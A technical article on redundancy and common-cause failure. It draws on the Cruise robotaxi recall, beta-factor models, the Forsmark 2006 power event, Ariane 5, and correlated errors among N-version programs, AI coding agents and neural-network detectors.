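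According to the recall filing published by NHTSA, the car's collision detection subsystem chose between pulling over and remaining stationary based on who or what was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case it classified the crash as a side impact and selected the pull-over. This was the wrong response, although the car carried it out correctly. The technical investigation found no hardware or software failure in the ordinary sense.

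Koopman traces the misjudgement to several causes. The car lost track of the pedestrian after the Nissan hit her, and it braked for something in the road ahead that it had not reliably identified as a person. Its own body blocked the lidar's view of the area near the bumper. Her feet and lower legs stayed in a side camera's view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. A map error also contributed to the decision to move.

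Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. One of them later described seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. If the car had waited just over three seconds longer, the staff could have looked before it moved. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed their permission to move.

There were reasons to favour pulling over. Cruise's cars had previously blocked roads and obstructed emergency crews in San Francisco, and a car left in a lane can cause another crash. But driving off with a person under the car is far more dangerous than staying in the lane. Suppose, for illustration, that staying for a few minutes carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious injury, and that driving off with someone under the car is certain to cause one. Pulling over is then safer only if the chance that somebody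 is under the car is below 1 in 10,000. The chance is far higher than that just after a car has hit something it can't identify and a pedestrian is missing from its records.

After a collision, a vehicle should stay stopped by default and move only if it has positive evidence that nobody is in the way. De-energize-to-trip circuits work the same way, keeping a valve open only while a healthy signal arrives. Cruise's car could move off without evidence that nobody was beneath it.

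Cruise recalled the software on 7 November 2023. NHTSA lists 950 affected units and a software update as the remedy. An update can add a rule for the situation the filing describes, in which a pedestrian is low on the ground in front of the car. It can't guarantee that the car will recognize the next unusual crash, so the rule for cases the software doesn't understand matters more.

### What fail-operational design requires

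Extra hardware wouldn't have helped the pedestrian, since the robotaxi's power, steering and brakes all worked. It helps when one of them fails and the car still has to reach a safe place. In an ordinary car, the driver can often still steer and brake by muscle power after the electrical assistance fails. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel needs a second electrical way to do both.

The amount of equipment depends on how the car is meant to end its trip.

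| What still works | What the car can do |
|---|---|
| Drive, steering, brakes and all-round sensing | Finish the trip slowly, pull over or stop in lane |
| Steering, brakes and all-round sensing | Coast to the edge of the road if it has enough speed, or stop in lane |
| Brakes and forward sensing | Stop in lane |
| Only a parking brake that holds without power | Stay where it has stopped |

A car travelling on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) can make an emergency stop in its lane in 5 seconds and 75 metres, braking at 6 m/s². A gentler stop on the hard shoulder, at 2 m/s², takes 15 seconds and 225 metres, and the car has to steer and monitor the next lane for much of that distance.

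The second power supply can be modest if the car only has to pull over. If the steering, brakes, computer and sensors together draw 1.5 kilowatts, running them for the 15 seconds needed to pull over takes only about 6 watt-hours, which even a small battery holds. Running them for another 20 minutes to finish a trip would take 500 watt-hours, plus the energy to move the car. But at 12 volts, 1.5 kilowatts requires a current of 125 amps, which an old or cold battery may not be able to deliver.

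The second steering motor must be able to steer the car alone, and the second brake needs its own controller and means of building up pressure. Both need a computer that can still find the edge of the road, which requires at least one forward sensor and one on the side the car will move towards. If a car has two steering motors but only one camera, it can still turn its wheels after the camera fails, but it has no sensor data to determine the direction.

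The equipment also has to work the first time, possibly after years of standing by. Ordinary driving can test some of it. For instance, the two steering motors can share the work, with each steering alone for a moment at the start of a trip. The reserve battery needs a test under load, because a weak one can show a normal voltage until something draws current from it. If any test fails, the car should stay parked or keep to roads where stopping in lane is acceptable. The second supply helps only if whatever disabled the first can't also disable it.

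## How much redundancy helps, and what a shared supply does to it

Redundancy means fitting more channels than a function needs, so that the function survives when one fails. In favourable conditions, a second channel makes losing the function almost a hundred times less likely. If both channels share a power supply, most of that gain can disappear. Whether this makes the machine dangerous depends on what it does without power.

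### Voting between channels

Suppose the casting cell gets a second light curtain with its own relay and switch in the motor supply. If the two switches are wired in series, the motors lose power when either one opens. Engineers call this *one-out-of-two* voting, because one channel is enough to stop the machine. In *two-out-of-two* voting, the switches are wired in parallel and the motors keep power until both open, so both channels have to respond.

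A one-out-of-two pair misses a trip only if both channels have failed, but either channel can stop the arm needlessly. With two-out-of-two voting, a single faulty channel can't stop the arm, but a single dead channel keeps it moving when somebody reaches in. Two-out-of-three voting stops the arm when any two channels signal a trip, so one channel can fail without causing a false trip or a missed one.

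The same reasoning applies to equipment that has to keep working. If either of a car's two steering motors can steer alone, the car loses its steering only when both fail, just as the one-out-of-two light curtains miss a trip only when both fail.

### The gain from independent channels

Suppose that each channel develops dangerous faults that its self-tests can't find, at a rate λ of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about once in 57 years. Technicians test the channel fully once a year and repair any fault they find. Just after a test, the channel almost certainly works. The probability that it has failed then grows steadily to λτ, where τ is the 8,760 hours between tests, and reaches 1.75 per cent just before the next one. The average over the year is

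λτ ÷ 2 = 8.8 × 10⁻³

This is the channel's *unavailability*, the share of time it could not do its job. It amounts to about 77 hours a year.

In a one-out-of-two pair with independent failures, the probability that both channels have failed t hours after a test is (λt)². Its average over the year is

(λτ)² ÷ 3 = 1.0 × 10⁻⁴

or about 54 minutes a year. Squaring the average for one channel would give 7.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is too low, because both channels are most likely to have failed at the same time of year, shortly before the test.

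For three independent channels, any of which can trip the machine, the average unavailability is (λτ)³ ÷ 4, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, which is 42 seconds a year. That figure is hard to believe because an event that disabled all three channels only once in 370,000 years would double it, and floods and badly calibrated test instruments are more common than that.

### The beta factor

The *beta factor* model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, adds such events in the simplest possible way. A fraction β of each channel's failures also disables the other channels, and the remaining failures are independent. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give the average unavailability of a one-out-of-two pair as

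((1 − β)λτ)² ÷ 3 + βλτ ÷ 2

The squared term covers independent failures that overlap, and βλτ ÷ 2 covers failures with a shared cause. With β at 5 per cent, overlapping failures contribute 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ to the pair's unavailability and shared causes contribute 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, for a total of 5.3 × 10⁻⁴. The 5 per cent of failures with a shared cause therefore account for more than four fifths of the total.

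A third channel almost eliminates the overlapping failures but leaves the shared causes unchanged, so the unavailability falls only to 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. In this model, adding channels can reduce the unavailability of a single channel by at most a factor of 1 ÷ β, which is 20 here. Jones (2025) writes in the NASA conference paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* that shared causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, which would limit the gain to a factor of ten. Jones concludes that using more than two or three identical units usually adds little.

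By contrast, testing the pair every six months lowers its unavailability to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. This helps more than adding a third channel, as long as the test also reveals shared faults.

Shared causes also produce false trips. For illustration, the table uses a rate of one false trip per channel every ten years, repair within three days, and a β of 5 per cent for false trips as well.

| Arrangement | Unavailability if independent | Unavailability with β = 5% | Average time between false trips |
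|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 10 years |
| One-out-of-two | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 years |
| One-out-of-three | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 years |
| Two-out-of-two | 1.8 × 10⁻² | 1.7 × 10⁻² | 190 years |
| Two-out-of-three | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 180 years |

If all failures were independent, two-out-of-three voting would miss three times as many trips as one-out-of-two. With shared causes included, it misses only about a third more, and its false trips are about 36 times rarer. This makes it attractive for a plant where every shutdown is expensive.

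Rausand and Lundteigen point out that the shared-cause term is the same for every voting scheme because, in the model, a shared cause disables every channel. In practice it may disable only two of three or two of four, so a third channel can help more than the table shows. The *binomial failure rate* model allows for this by giving each channel its own chance of surviving a shock. The analyst then has to estimate how often shocks occur and how many channels each one disables.

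### How engineers estimate beta

Joint failures are rare at any one plant, so few engineers can measure β directly. IEC 61508 offers a checklist instead. The analyst answers 37 questions on topics such as separation, diversity, training and environmental testing, adds up the scores and looks up β in a table. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, the resulting β is between 0.5 and 5 per cent for logic and between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and final elements.

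An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, grades eight aspects of a system's design, operation and environment. The worst grades on all eight give a β of 30 per cent, and the best give 0.1 per cent. The one-out-of-two pair has an unavailability of 2.7 × 10⁻³ at the higher β and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ at the lower.

Critics object that β is more a judgement than a measurement. Rausand and Lundteigen list several complaints about the IEC 61508 checklist. Even designers find some questions hard to answer, such as whether all components are "conservatively rated". The scores seem somewhat arbitrary, and the standard doesn't explain them. A plant's β may not change when one or two weaknesses are corrected, so the method gives little reason to improve.

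Norwegian researchers have tried to replace these judgements with field data. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) draws on a review of about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and on discussions of the failures with operating staff. Its suggested values of β are two to four times those in the industry's 2013 handbook, rising from 5 to 12 per cent for shutdown valves, from 5 to 20 per cent for fire dampers, and from 7 to 15 per cent for gas and fire detectors. With β at 12 per cent, the pair in the example would be unavailable 1.1 × 10⁻³ of the time, about twice the figure for 5 per cent.

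The new values still involve judgement. Of 279 hidden dangerous failures in shutdown valves, 68 belonged to a shared-cause event. That is 24 per cent, double the suggested β. The two numbers need not match, because an event that disables two valves out of ten leaves most pairs with at least one working valve. But converting one into the other takes further assumptions. Joint failures also varied widely between installations, from none in certain equipment groups to a great many, so an average β may not fit any particular plant.

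Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, says the checklist's values are often too cautious, which can lead designers to add equipment they don't need. The Norwegian data suggest the values are not cautious enough, at least for oil and gas, where all the suggested values exceed the checklist's 10 per cent limit for sensors and valves. Govardhan Rao also finds that most shared failures in railway safety data come from operation, while the checklist concentrates on design. If that is typical, two plants with identical drawings can have quite different values of β. A sensible approach is to calculate the result for several values and see whether the design is still acceptable at 15 or 20 per cent.

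### Root causes and coupling factors

To reduce β, designers have to know why channels fail together. In *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand distinguishes the *root cause*, which is the reason an item failed, from the *coupling factor*, which is whatever exposed several items to the same root cause. If a fan stops and two computers overheat, the stopped fan is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that both computers rely on it.

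| What the channels share | Example of an event that disables both |
|---|---|
| Power | A voltage converter fails |
| Ground connection | A corroded ground terminal shifts the readings of both sensors |
| Cooling | Both computers overheat when a fan stops |
| Location | A leaking pipe soaks both cabinets |
| Maintenance | A technician calibrates both sensors with the same faulty instrument |
| Clock | The common time source jumps, and both computers reject every message as too old |
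| Network | A switch fails, and neither computer receives sensor data |

Two computers may also share their software, in which case one programming error can defeat both.

Designers can reduce shared failures by making the root cause rarer or by removing the coupling factor that lets it affect several channels. If two computers share a fan, a better fan makes overheating rarer, while giving each computer its own fan means that one fan failure disables only one computer. More reliable parts also reduce independent failures. Removing a coupling factor protects against root causes that nobody has foreseen, as long as they act through that factor. For example, putting two computers in separate rooms keeps a leaking pipe, a small fire or a careless forklift driver from disabling both, whether or not the designer considered any of these.

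A shared cause doesn't always make all the channels fail at once. In Rausand's example, high humidity in a room makes all the gas detectors there more likely to fail, but they may fail months apart. A technician who finds one corroded detector should inspect the others immediately rather than at their next scheduled test.

### Calculating the effect of a shared supply

The beta factor is useful for shared causes that are too numerous or too obscure to list. Engineers can include a known shared cause in the calculation as a separate event. In Rausand's example, two pressure sensors are connected to a vessel through the same small opening. His model includes "opening plugged with solids" and "both sensors miscalibrated" alongside the random failures of each sensor.

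A common power supply works the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that two computers each fail with a probability of 10⁻⁴ during a working shift, and that the supply they share fails with a probability of 10⁻⁵. Either computer can do the job alone. The probability of losing both is then approximately

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁵ = 1.001 × 10⁻⁵

An engineer who overlooked the supply would calculate a risk of 10⁻⁸, which is a thousand times too low. The supply is a tenth as likely to fail as either computer, but it accounts for nearly all the risk, so buying better computers or adding a third would make almost no difference.

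With separate supplies, each set of computer and supply fails with a probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and both fail with a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. The second supply therefore reduces the risk by a factor of more than 800, if the two supplies fail independently.

The shared supply accounts for 10⁻⁵ of each computer's total of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, which corresponds to a beta factor (β) of 9 per cent. An engineer who models the supply as a separate event should use a lower β for the remaining causes to avoid counting the supply twice.

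### When losing the supply is dangerous

The calculation gives the probability that both channels lose power, but the default failure state determines whether that is dangerous. The two light-curtain channels in the casting cell are de-energize-to-trip, so if they share a supply and it fails, the arm stops needlessly. The shared supply therefore mainly results in lost production time.

For a fail-operational pair, such as two computers that steer a car, losing the shared supply ends the function. The wiring may be identical to that of a machine that can safely stop, but the car's designer has to treat the shared supply as one of the main hazards.

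A de-energize-to-trip pair is protected only against a complete loss of power. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth of Electrical Systems and Grid Interaction* (2009) warns that low voltage, air pressure or hydraulic pressure can leave a control system in an unpredictable state. It recommends a monitor that treats any value outside the normal range as a complete loss, so that the system trips. A voltage surge can also weld the contacts of both relays or damage both output circuits so that they stay on.

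One supply can also feed some functions that are safe without power and others that are not. In a nuclear plant, cutting power to the shutdown system inserts the control rods. But if losing power also opened the relief valves of a pressurised water reactor, coolant would escape. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency recommends that such valves hold their position when power fails and that an alarm with its own supply alert the operators.

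Sharing batteries can also defeat the voting. If four channels vote two-out-of-four and run on two batteries, the failure of one battery cuts power to two channels. In a de-energize-to-trip design, the logic counts this as two votes for a trip. In 1992, staff at the Millstone 2 plant in the United States found that losing one of its two safety power systems would set off emergency equipment in this way.

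With three channels on two batteries, one battery has to power two channels. Losing that battery can cause a false trip or, depending on the design, leave the logic unable to reach two votes when a trip is needed. One remedy is to have the logic ignore unpowered channels and rely on the rest.

### The Forsmark event of 25 July 2006

At Forsmark 1, a Swedish nuclear reactor, a single grid disturbance disabled two of four backup power supplies and prevented two emergency diesel generators from connecting. The plant had four sets of safety equipment, called trains A to D. Each had a diesel generator and an *uninterruptible power supply* (UPS), which was meant to keep instruments and controls running without a break. According to the European Nuclear Society, each UPS had one converter that charged batteries from the AC network and another that turned battery power back into AC.

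At 13:20, a maintenance error in the switchyard caused a short circuit. The generator voltage dropped, and the voltage controller acted to compensate. When the plant disconnected from the grid, the voltage overshot to about 120 per cent of normal, and the surge reached all four trains.

Within about two seconds, the UPSs in trains A and B shut down. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency says the other two kept running by "pure chance", because their protective settings happened to differ slightly. The UPSs were also set to shut down at a lower voltage than the battery chargers. If the chargers had tripped first, the batteries could have kept supplying the instruments, and the event would have been less severe.

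All four diesel generators started. A generator could connect only after a tachometer confirmed that it was running at the right speed. In trains A and B, the tachometer drew its power from the failed UPS, so those two generators ran but couldn't deliver power. *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007), the annual report of Sweden's two nuclear regulators, SKI and SSI, instead states that these two diesels stopped. Both accounts attribute the failure to the missing UPS power.

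The loss of trains A and B also sent their instrument signals to zero. The two-out-of-four voting logic wrongly treated this as a valid demand and opened relief valves. Steam escaped from the reactor faster than the auxiliary pumps in trains C and D could replace the water. The water level fell by about two metres before the pressure was low enough for larger pumps to restore it.

The operators had to manage this while many of their displays were dark. After 22 minutes they noticed that part of the plant had power from a second grid connection, and they connected trains A and B to it by hand. A further backup, a gas turbine, was unavailable because its control system had also lost power.

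SKI and SSI state that the core had sufficient cooling throughout and that no radioactive material escaped. The event report reproduced by the Laka Foundation rates the event at level 2 on the seven-level international scale, up from level 1 because of the common cause failure of the UPSs. The higher rating seems right because, although the two surviving trains were enough that day, only slight differences between settings had kept the surge from disabling them too, and nobody had chosen those differences as a protection.

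The root cause was the surge. The coupling factors were that all four trains were connected to the same network and used the same type of UPS with nearly the same settings. The tachometers added a dependency within each train, because the diesel generator needed some of the lost power in order to replace it.

Some of these weaknesses came from modernization. Until 1993 the plant supplied its instruments from motor-driven generators, whose rotating mass carries them through brief disturbances. The engineers who replaced them with electronic UPSs didn't consider surges of this size. Widely used design standards were also based on a maximum voltage of about 120 per cent of normal. Two years after this surge, one at Olkiluoto 1 in Finland reached 150 per cent. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2013), investigations after the two events found similar or related weaknesses at other reactors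 around the world.

The Swedish regulator set conditions for restarting Forsmark 1 and 2 in a message published by the electricity exchange Nord Pool (2006). The operator had to make the battery-backed network more resistant to high voltages, secure the electrical supply from the diesel generators, and ensure that control-room displays would keep working during a power loss. According to the Laka Foundation's copy of the event report, the speed measurement on two of the diesels would also get a different power supply.

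### Finding shared supplies in time

Separate supplies are the most direct defence, but they have to be separate all the way back to the power source, since two converters on one battery both depend on that battery. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency applies the same rule to what a backup supply itself needs, such as control voltage, cooling, fuel, lubrication and compressed air. Redundant channels should also be physically apart and electrically isolated, so that a fire or short circuit in one doesn't spread to the other.

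To find hidden connections, engineers can draw a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts from an unwanted outcome and traces the combinations of failures that could cause it. They then look for items that appear in more than one branch. In a fault tree for Forsmark's train A, "UPS off" would have appeared in two branches, because it left the instruments needing another source of power and also kept the diesel generator from providing it. The search works only if the tree includes small items such as tachometers, fans and displays.

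Many analyses stop too early because the rules require them to consider only one failure at a time. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency notes that plants generally did not consider the simultaneous loss of several uninterruptible power supplies credible, so they had no procedures for it. When a Belgian plant examined the loss of two of three such supplies, its staff found the situation hard to manage and had to write a special procedure.

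A test can reveal connections that are missing from the drawings, but only if it removes the supply. If technicians start a diesel generator while its UPS is working, the tachometer has power and the generator connects, so repeating the test every month would not reveal the problem at Forsmark. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency therefore recommends that tests reproduce real operating conditions, including the state of auxiliary and control supplies. In 2006, staff at Forsmark 2 tested the switching between alternative power connections and found faults that normal testing had missed. These faults would have prevented automatic switching in some disturbances.

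A useful test also lowers the voltage gradually, since equipment may behave differently at 80 per cent of its normal voltage than at zero. It should include the return of power too. Such tests carry some risk, so technicians should remove one supply at a time while the machine is in a state where losing the function would be harmless.

### Two computers and one voltage converter

Suppose a walking robot has two computers, either of which can keep it balanced, and a single converter that reduces the main battery's 48 volts to 12 volts for both. With the probabilities from the earlier example, the robot has about a 10⁻⁵ chance per shift of losing both computers and falling, almost entirely because of the converter. A capacitor on the battery side, like the reserve for sitting down, doesn't help, because its energy has to pass through the failed converter.

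Giving each computer its own converter reduces the probability to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, but only if nothing else is shared. If the shared battery fails with a probability of 10⁻⁶ per shift, the total is about 10⁻⁶. The second converter then reduces the risk by a factor of ten instead of 800, and the battery is now the largest risk. The capacitor helps here because it can power the motors and either converter while the robot sits down.

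The designer also has to keep the two 12-volt circuits apart. If the converter outputs are joined so that each can supply both computers, a short circuit in one computer can pull down the voltage of the other, and a converter that produces too much voltage could destroy both computers. Separate outputs, each with its own fuses and overvoltage protection, avoid this. Mounting the converters on different heat sinks prevents one blocked fan from overheating both.

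A fault tree for the robot might show that both computers send their commands through a network switch powered by the first converter. If that converter fails, the second computer keeps running, but its commands never reach the motors. The tachometer at Forsmark had the same flaw. The tilt sensor, the joint encoders and the circuit that decides which computer is in charge need the same check.

The final test is to hang the robot in a safety harness and switch off each converter in turn, while it stands and then at different points in its stride. The robot passes if it stays balanced every time. Technicians should repeat the test with a slowly falling voltage and again after any change to the wiring.

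The casting arm's two safety computers can only hold the brakes open or release them, so they could reasonably keep sharing one converter, with a monitor that cuts the power if the voltage leaves its normal range. If the converter fails, the brakes clamp and the factory loses some production. Money for a second converter would be better spent on testing the brakes.

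## Why copies and variants of software and learned models fail together

Two computers with separate power supplies, fans and cabinets can still fail at the same moment if they run the same program. Software doesn't wear out, so an error is present from installation and takes effect when a particular input or internal state triggers it. Two copies that receive the same input therefore fail together, however far apart they are.

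For identical software, the beta factor can be close to 1. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts Humphreys' checklist to software in nuclear control systems. It raises the maximum beta factor from 30 to 99.9 per cent to cover programs with little diversity. At that value, a second copy protects against almost none of the software's errors. The paper adds that small differences in maintenance or input data can keep one copy from failing, much as slightly different settings did for two power supplies at Forsmark.

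### Identical copies

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. One was active, and the other was a running backup with the same hardware and software. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reports that both failed because their software tried to store a number related to horizontal velocity that was too large for a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767.

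The software came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal velocity more slowly, so the number had always fitted. Engineers had protected only four of the seven conversions of this kind against overflow. The calculation aligned the unit before launch and wasn't needed in flight, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because Ariane 4 had once required that.

When the error occurred, each unit reported a fault and shut down its processor, as designed. The backup stopped first, and the active unit followed within a fraction of a second. The rocket's main computer then interpreted the active unit's diagnostic message as flight data and turned the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

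Shutting down is a sensible default after a random hardware fault, because the other unit is probably healthy. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board attributed the choice of this default to a habit of considering only random faults. A third identical unit would have shut down too, but a different default might have saved the rocket. *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, from the European Space Agency (ESA), recommends that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best available data. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) lists corrective measures that include keeping the processor running after a fault and switching off the alignment function after lift-off. A unit that keeps sending data after a real hardware fault may send nonsense, so the receiver also needs a warning that the data are doubtful.

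Elapsed time can also trigger a shared error. The Boeing 787's generator control units reportedly had a software counter that would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. All the units could then enter failsafe mode at once, leaving the aircraft without AC power. The 248 days fit a counter that stores hundredths of a second as a signed 32-bit number, which overflows after 2³¹ ÷ (100 × 86,400), or 248.6 days. Disconnecting a faulty generator is a good default only while others can carry the load. Restarting the units on different days would stop the counters from overflowing together but would not remove the error. A fleet of cars running one software version has the same weakness on a larger scale.

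### Why different programs fail on the same inputs

One remedy is *N-version programming*, in which N separate teams each write a program from the same specification. The programs run in parallel, and a voter passes on the majority answer. The idea comes from hardware, where parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that this independence doesn't automatically carry over to design errors.

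In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out how often such programs fail together. Their central idea is that some inputs are harder than others, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains. For each input, let θ be the fraction of all the programs teams might write that would fail on it. The average of θ over all inputs is p, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input.

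If two teams work without any contact, the probability that both programs fail on a given input is θ². Averaging this over all inputs gives

probability that both fail = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

The last step is the definition of variance. An engineer who assumed independent failures would calculate the probability of both programs failing as p². Since a variance can't be negative, the actual probability for two programs written by independent teams is at least p², and it equals p² only if every input is equally hard.

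For example, suppose that half of all programs fail on each of a particular 1 per cent of inputs, and that no program fails on the rest. A single program then fails on 0.5 per cent of inputs on average. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.0025 per cent of inputs. They actually both fail on 1 per cent × ½ × ½, or 0.25 per cent, which is a hundred times as many. The table compares this case with three others in which a single program also fails on 0.5 per cent of inputs.

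| Share of inputs that cause failures | Share of programs that fail on them | Two programs both fail | At least two of three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | 0.0025% | 0.0075% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 0.625% | 80% | 0.4% | 0.56% |

In the third row, a majority vote among three programs is no better than one program. In the fourth it is worse, because most programs get the hard inputs wrong and outvote the one that gets them right. Eckhardt and Lee derive a condition under which several versions beat one. In these examples, whether they do depends on whether most programs handle the hard inputs correctly.

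Littlewood and Miller later extended the theory to programs written by different methods. Each method has its own θ, and the covariance between the two θs replaces the variance. The covariance can be negative. If programs written by one method tend to fail only on inputs that programs written by the other usually handle correctly, the pair fails together less often than independence predicts. To get this result, designers need methods whose programs tend to fail on different inputs, and separating the teams doesn't provide them.

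### The Knight–Leveson experiment and its repetition

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million random inputs.

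In Knight and Leveson's experiment, six of the programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently. On two of these inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99 per cent confidence level.

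Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson say it examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. The result therefore doesn't settle whether voting is worth the money.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. The agents were given the original specification in 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Of those 48, 27 never failed on a million further inputs. On 429 of the inputs, at least two programs failed together, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

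Most of the failing programs made the same geometrical mistake. It affected two of the specification's 15 conditions, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them, so these programs wrongly rejected some points that fit. Several agents made the mistake, and it occurred in Python, Rust and Pascal. In 81 of 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

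A few other failures occurred because the specification was unclear about how to measure a certain angle. Two formulas that are equivalent in exact arithmetic gave different answers with the required rounding tolerance. Voting can't resolve that kind of ambiguity, since the majority's reading may not be the one the customer meant.

Majority voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took each group's majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 of the groups never failed. The researchers call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

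The averages make the improvement look larger than it would be for a typical program. One program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the average of 387. The other 47 failed about 173 times on average. In 10,296 of the groups, at least two programs never failed on their own, so the majority couldn't fail.

Almost all the failures that remain after voting come from 419 inputs. The results fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on all of these inputs. A random group of three would then have a 31.3 per cent chance of including at least two of the 18, which would give an average of 131 failures per group. Voting protected against the one very bad program, and no group failed more than 419 times, but it did much less against the mistake that many programs shared.

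A larger study suggests that these results extend beyond one old specification. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve language models attempt 224 programming-contest problems, and counted a solution as correct only if it passed every test. A majority vote among five solutions raised the average success rate from 88 to 91 per cent, which is 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the solutions came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the possible gain. Using different models helped far more than using different programming languages or wording the request differently.

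### Shared errors in learned models

A learned model can inherit errors from its training data, as a program can from its specification. Suppose the casting cell uses a second model to check how the first identifies objects in the bin. If both learned from the same photographs and none shows a grey glove, both may mistake a glove for a casting. If the people who labelled the photographs marked some gloves as castings, both models learn the mistake. Both may also be modified versions of one pretrained model and have its weaknesses, even if their developers never exchanged data. If they use the same camera, steam on the lens affects both.

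Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) measured some of these effects for an insurer in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*. They trained several kinds of image classifier on the same pictures. Two convolutional networks made strongly correlated errors, but their errors were only weakly correlated with those of other kinds of model. Errors were correlated more widely among the language models they fine-tuned on financial news.

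They also trained eight models to predict house prices, leaving a different input out of each. The errors of all eight were moderately to strongly correlated, most strongly among models that kept the most informative inputs, such as location and income. A designer can expect similarly correlated errors from two perception models that rely mainly on the same camera, even if their secondary sensors differ.

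Their evidence on shared base models is weaker. They found that a base model that performed well on one image task tended to perform well on others. This shows that the quality of a base model carries over to the models built on it, but not that models built on the same base fail on the same images. They also used small training sets and did not try to maximize the models' accuracy.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared detectors' errors object by object in a driving simulator, counting both missed objects and false detections. One detector, YOLOv8n, made errors on 19.4 per cent of objects. YOLOv8n and a second detector of a different design were both wrong on 9.6 per cent. Five different detectors were all wrong on 4.4 per cent.

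At least one of the first two detectors was wrong on 27.5 per cent of objects, and both were wrong on 9.6 per cent. Their separate error rates therefore add up to 37.1 per cent. If the errors were independent, both detectors would be wrong on at most about 3.4 per cent of objects, and the measured overlap was nearly three times that. The second detector was wrong on roughly half of the objects that the first got wrong, which corresponds to a β of about 50 per cent in the beta factor model. Engineers often assume 5 or 10 per cent for hardware.

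Using the same detector with several cameras helped less. With two cameras 30 centimetres apart, shared errors occurred on 15.5 per cent of objects. With five cameras, the figure was 9.7 per cent, about the same as with two different detectors and a single camera. Pairing YOLOv8n with another YOLO model gave 14 to 16 per cent, about the same as adding a second camera. The pair with the fewest shared errors, 7.1 per cent, included the detector that was weakest on its own.

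These percentages assume a perfect voter that always picks the correct detector, and real voters do worse. On a standard accuracy score between 0 and 1, the best single detector reached 0.588. A majority vote raised this to 0.609 with four detectors but lowered it to 0.559 with five. All the pictures came from one simulated town, so the results don't show how well the detectors would handle rare hazards on real roads.

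In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025), Gao, Wen and Machida tested three neural networks on 6,315 pictures of German road signs. All three had learned from the same training set.

| System | Correct | Dangerous misreadings |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17% | 45 |
| VGG16 | 97.37% | 20 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | 17 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 |
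| Weighted vote | 98.40% | 11 |

The majority vote was less accurate than the best network alone. If the three networks' errors had been independent, at least two would have been wrong on only about 0.3 per cent of the pictures. The vote was wrong on 2.1 per cent, about seven times as many. It did slightly worse than necessary because the system used AlexNet's answer when all three networks disagreed, although AlexNet was the least accurate.

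The weighted vote adds up the probabilities that the networks assign to each sign, giving more weight to networks that seldom make dangerous mistakes, such as reading a speed limit of 20 as 70. It made 17 fewer errors than the best single network, and 6 fewer dangerous ones, which is a useful but small improvement for running three networks.

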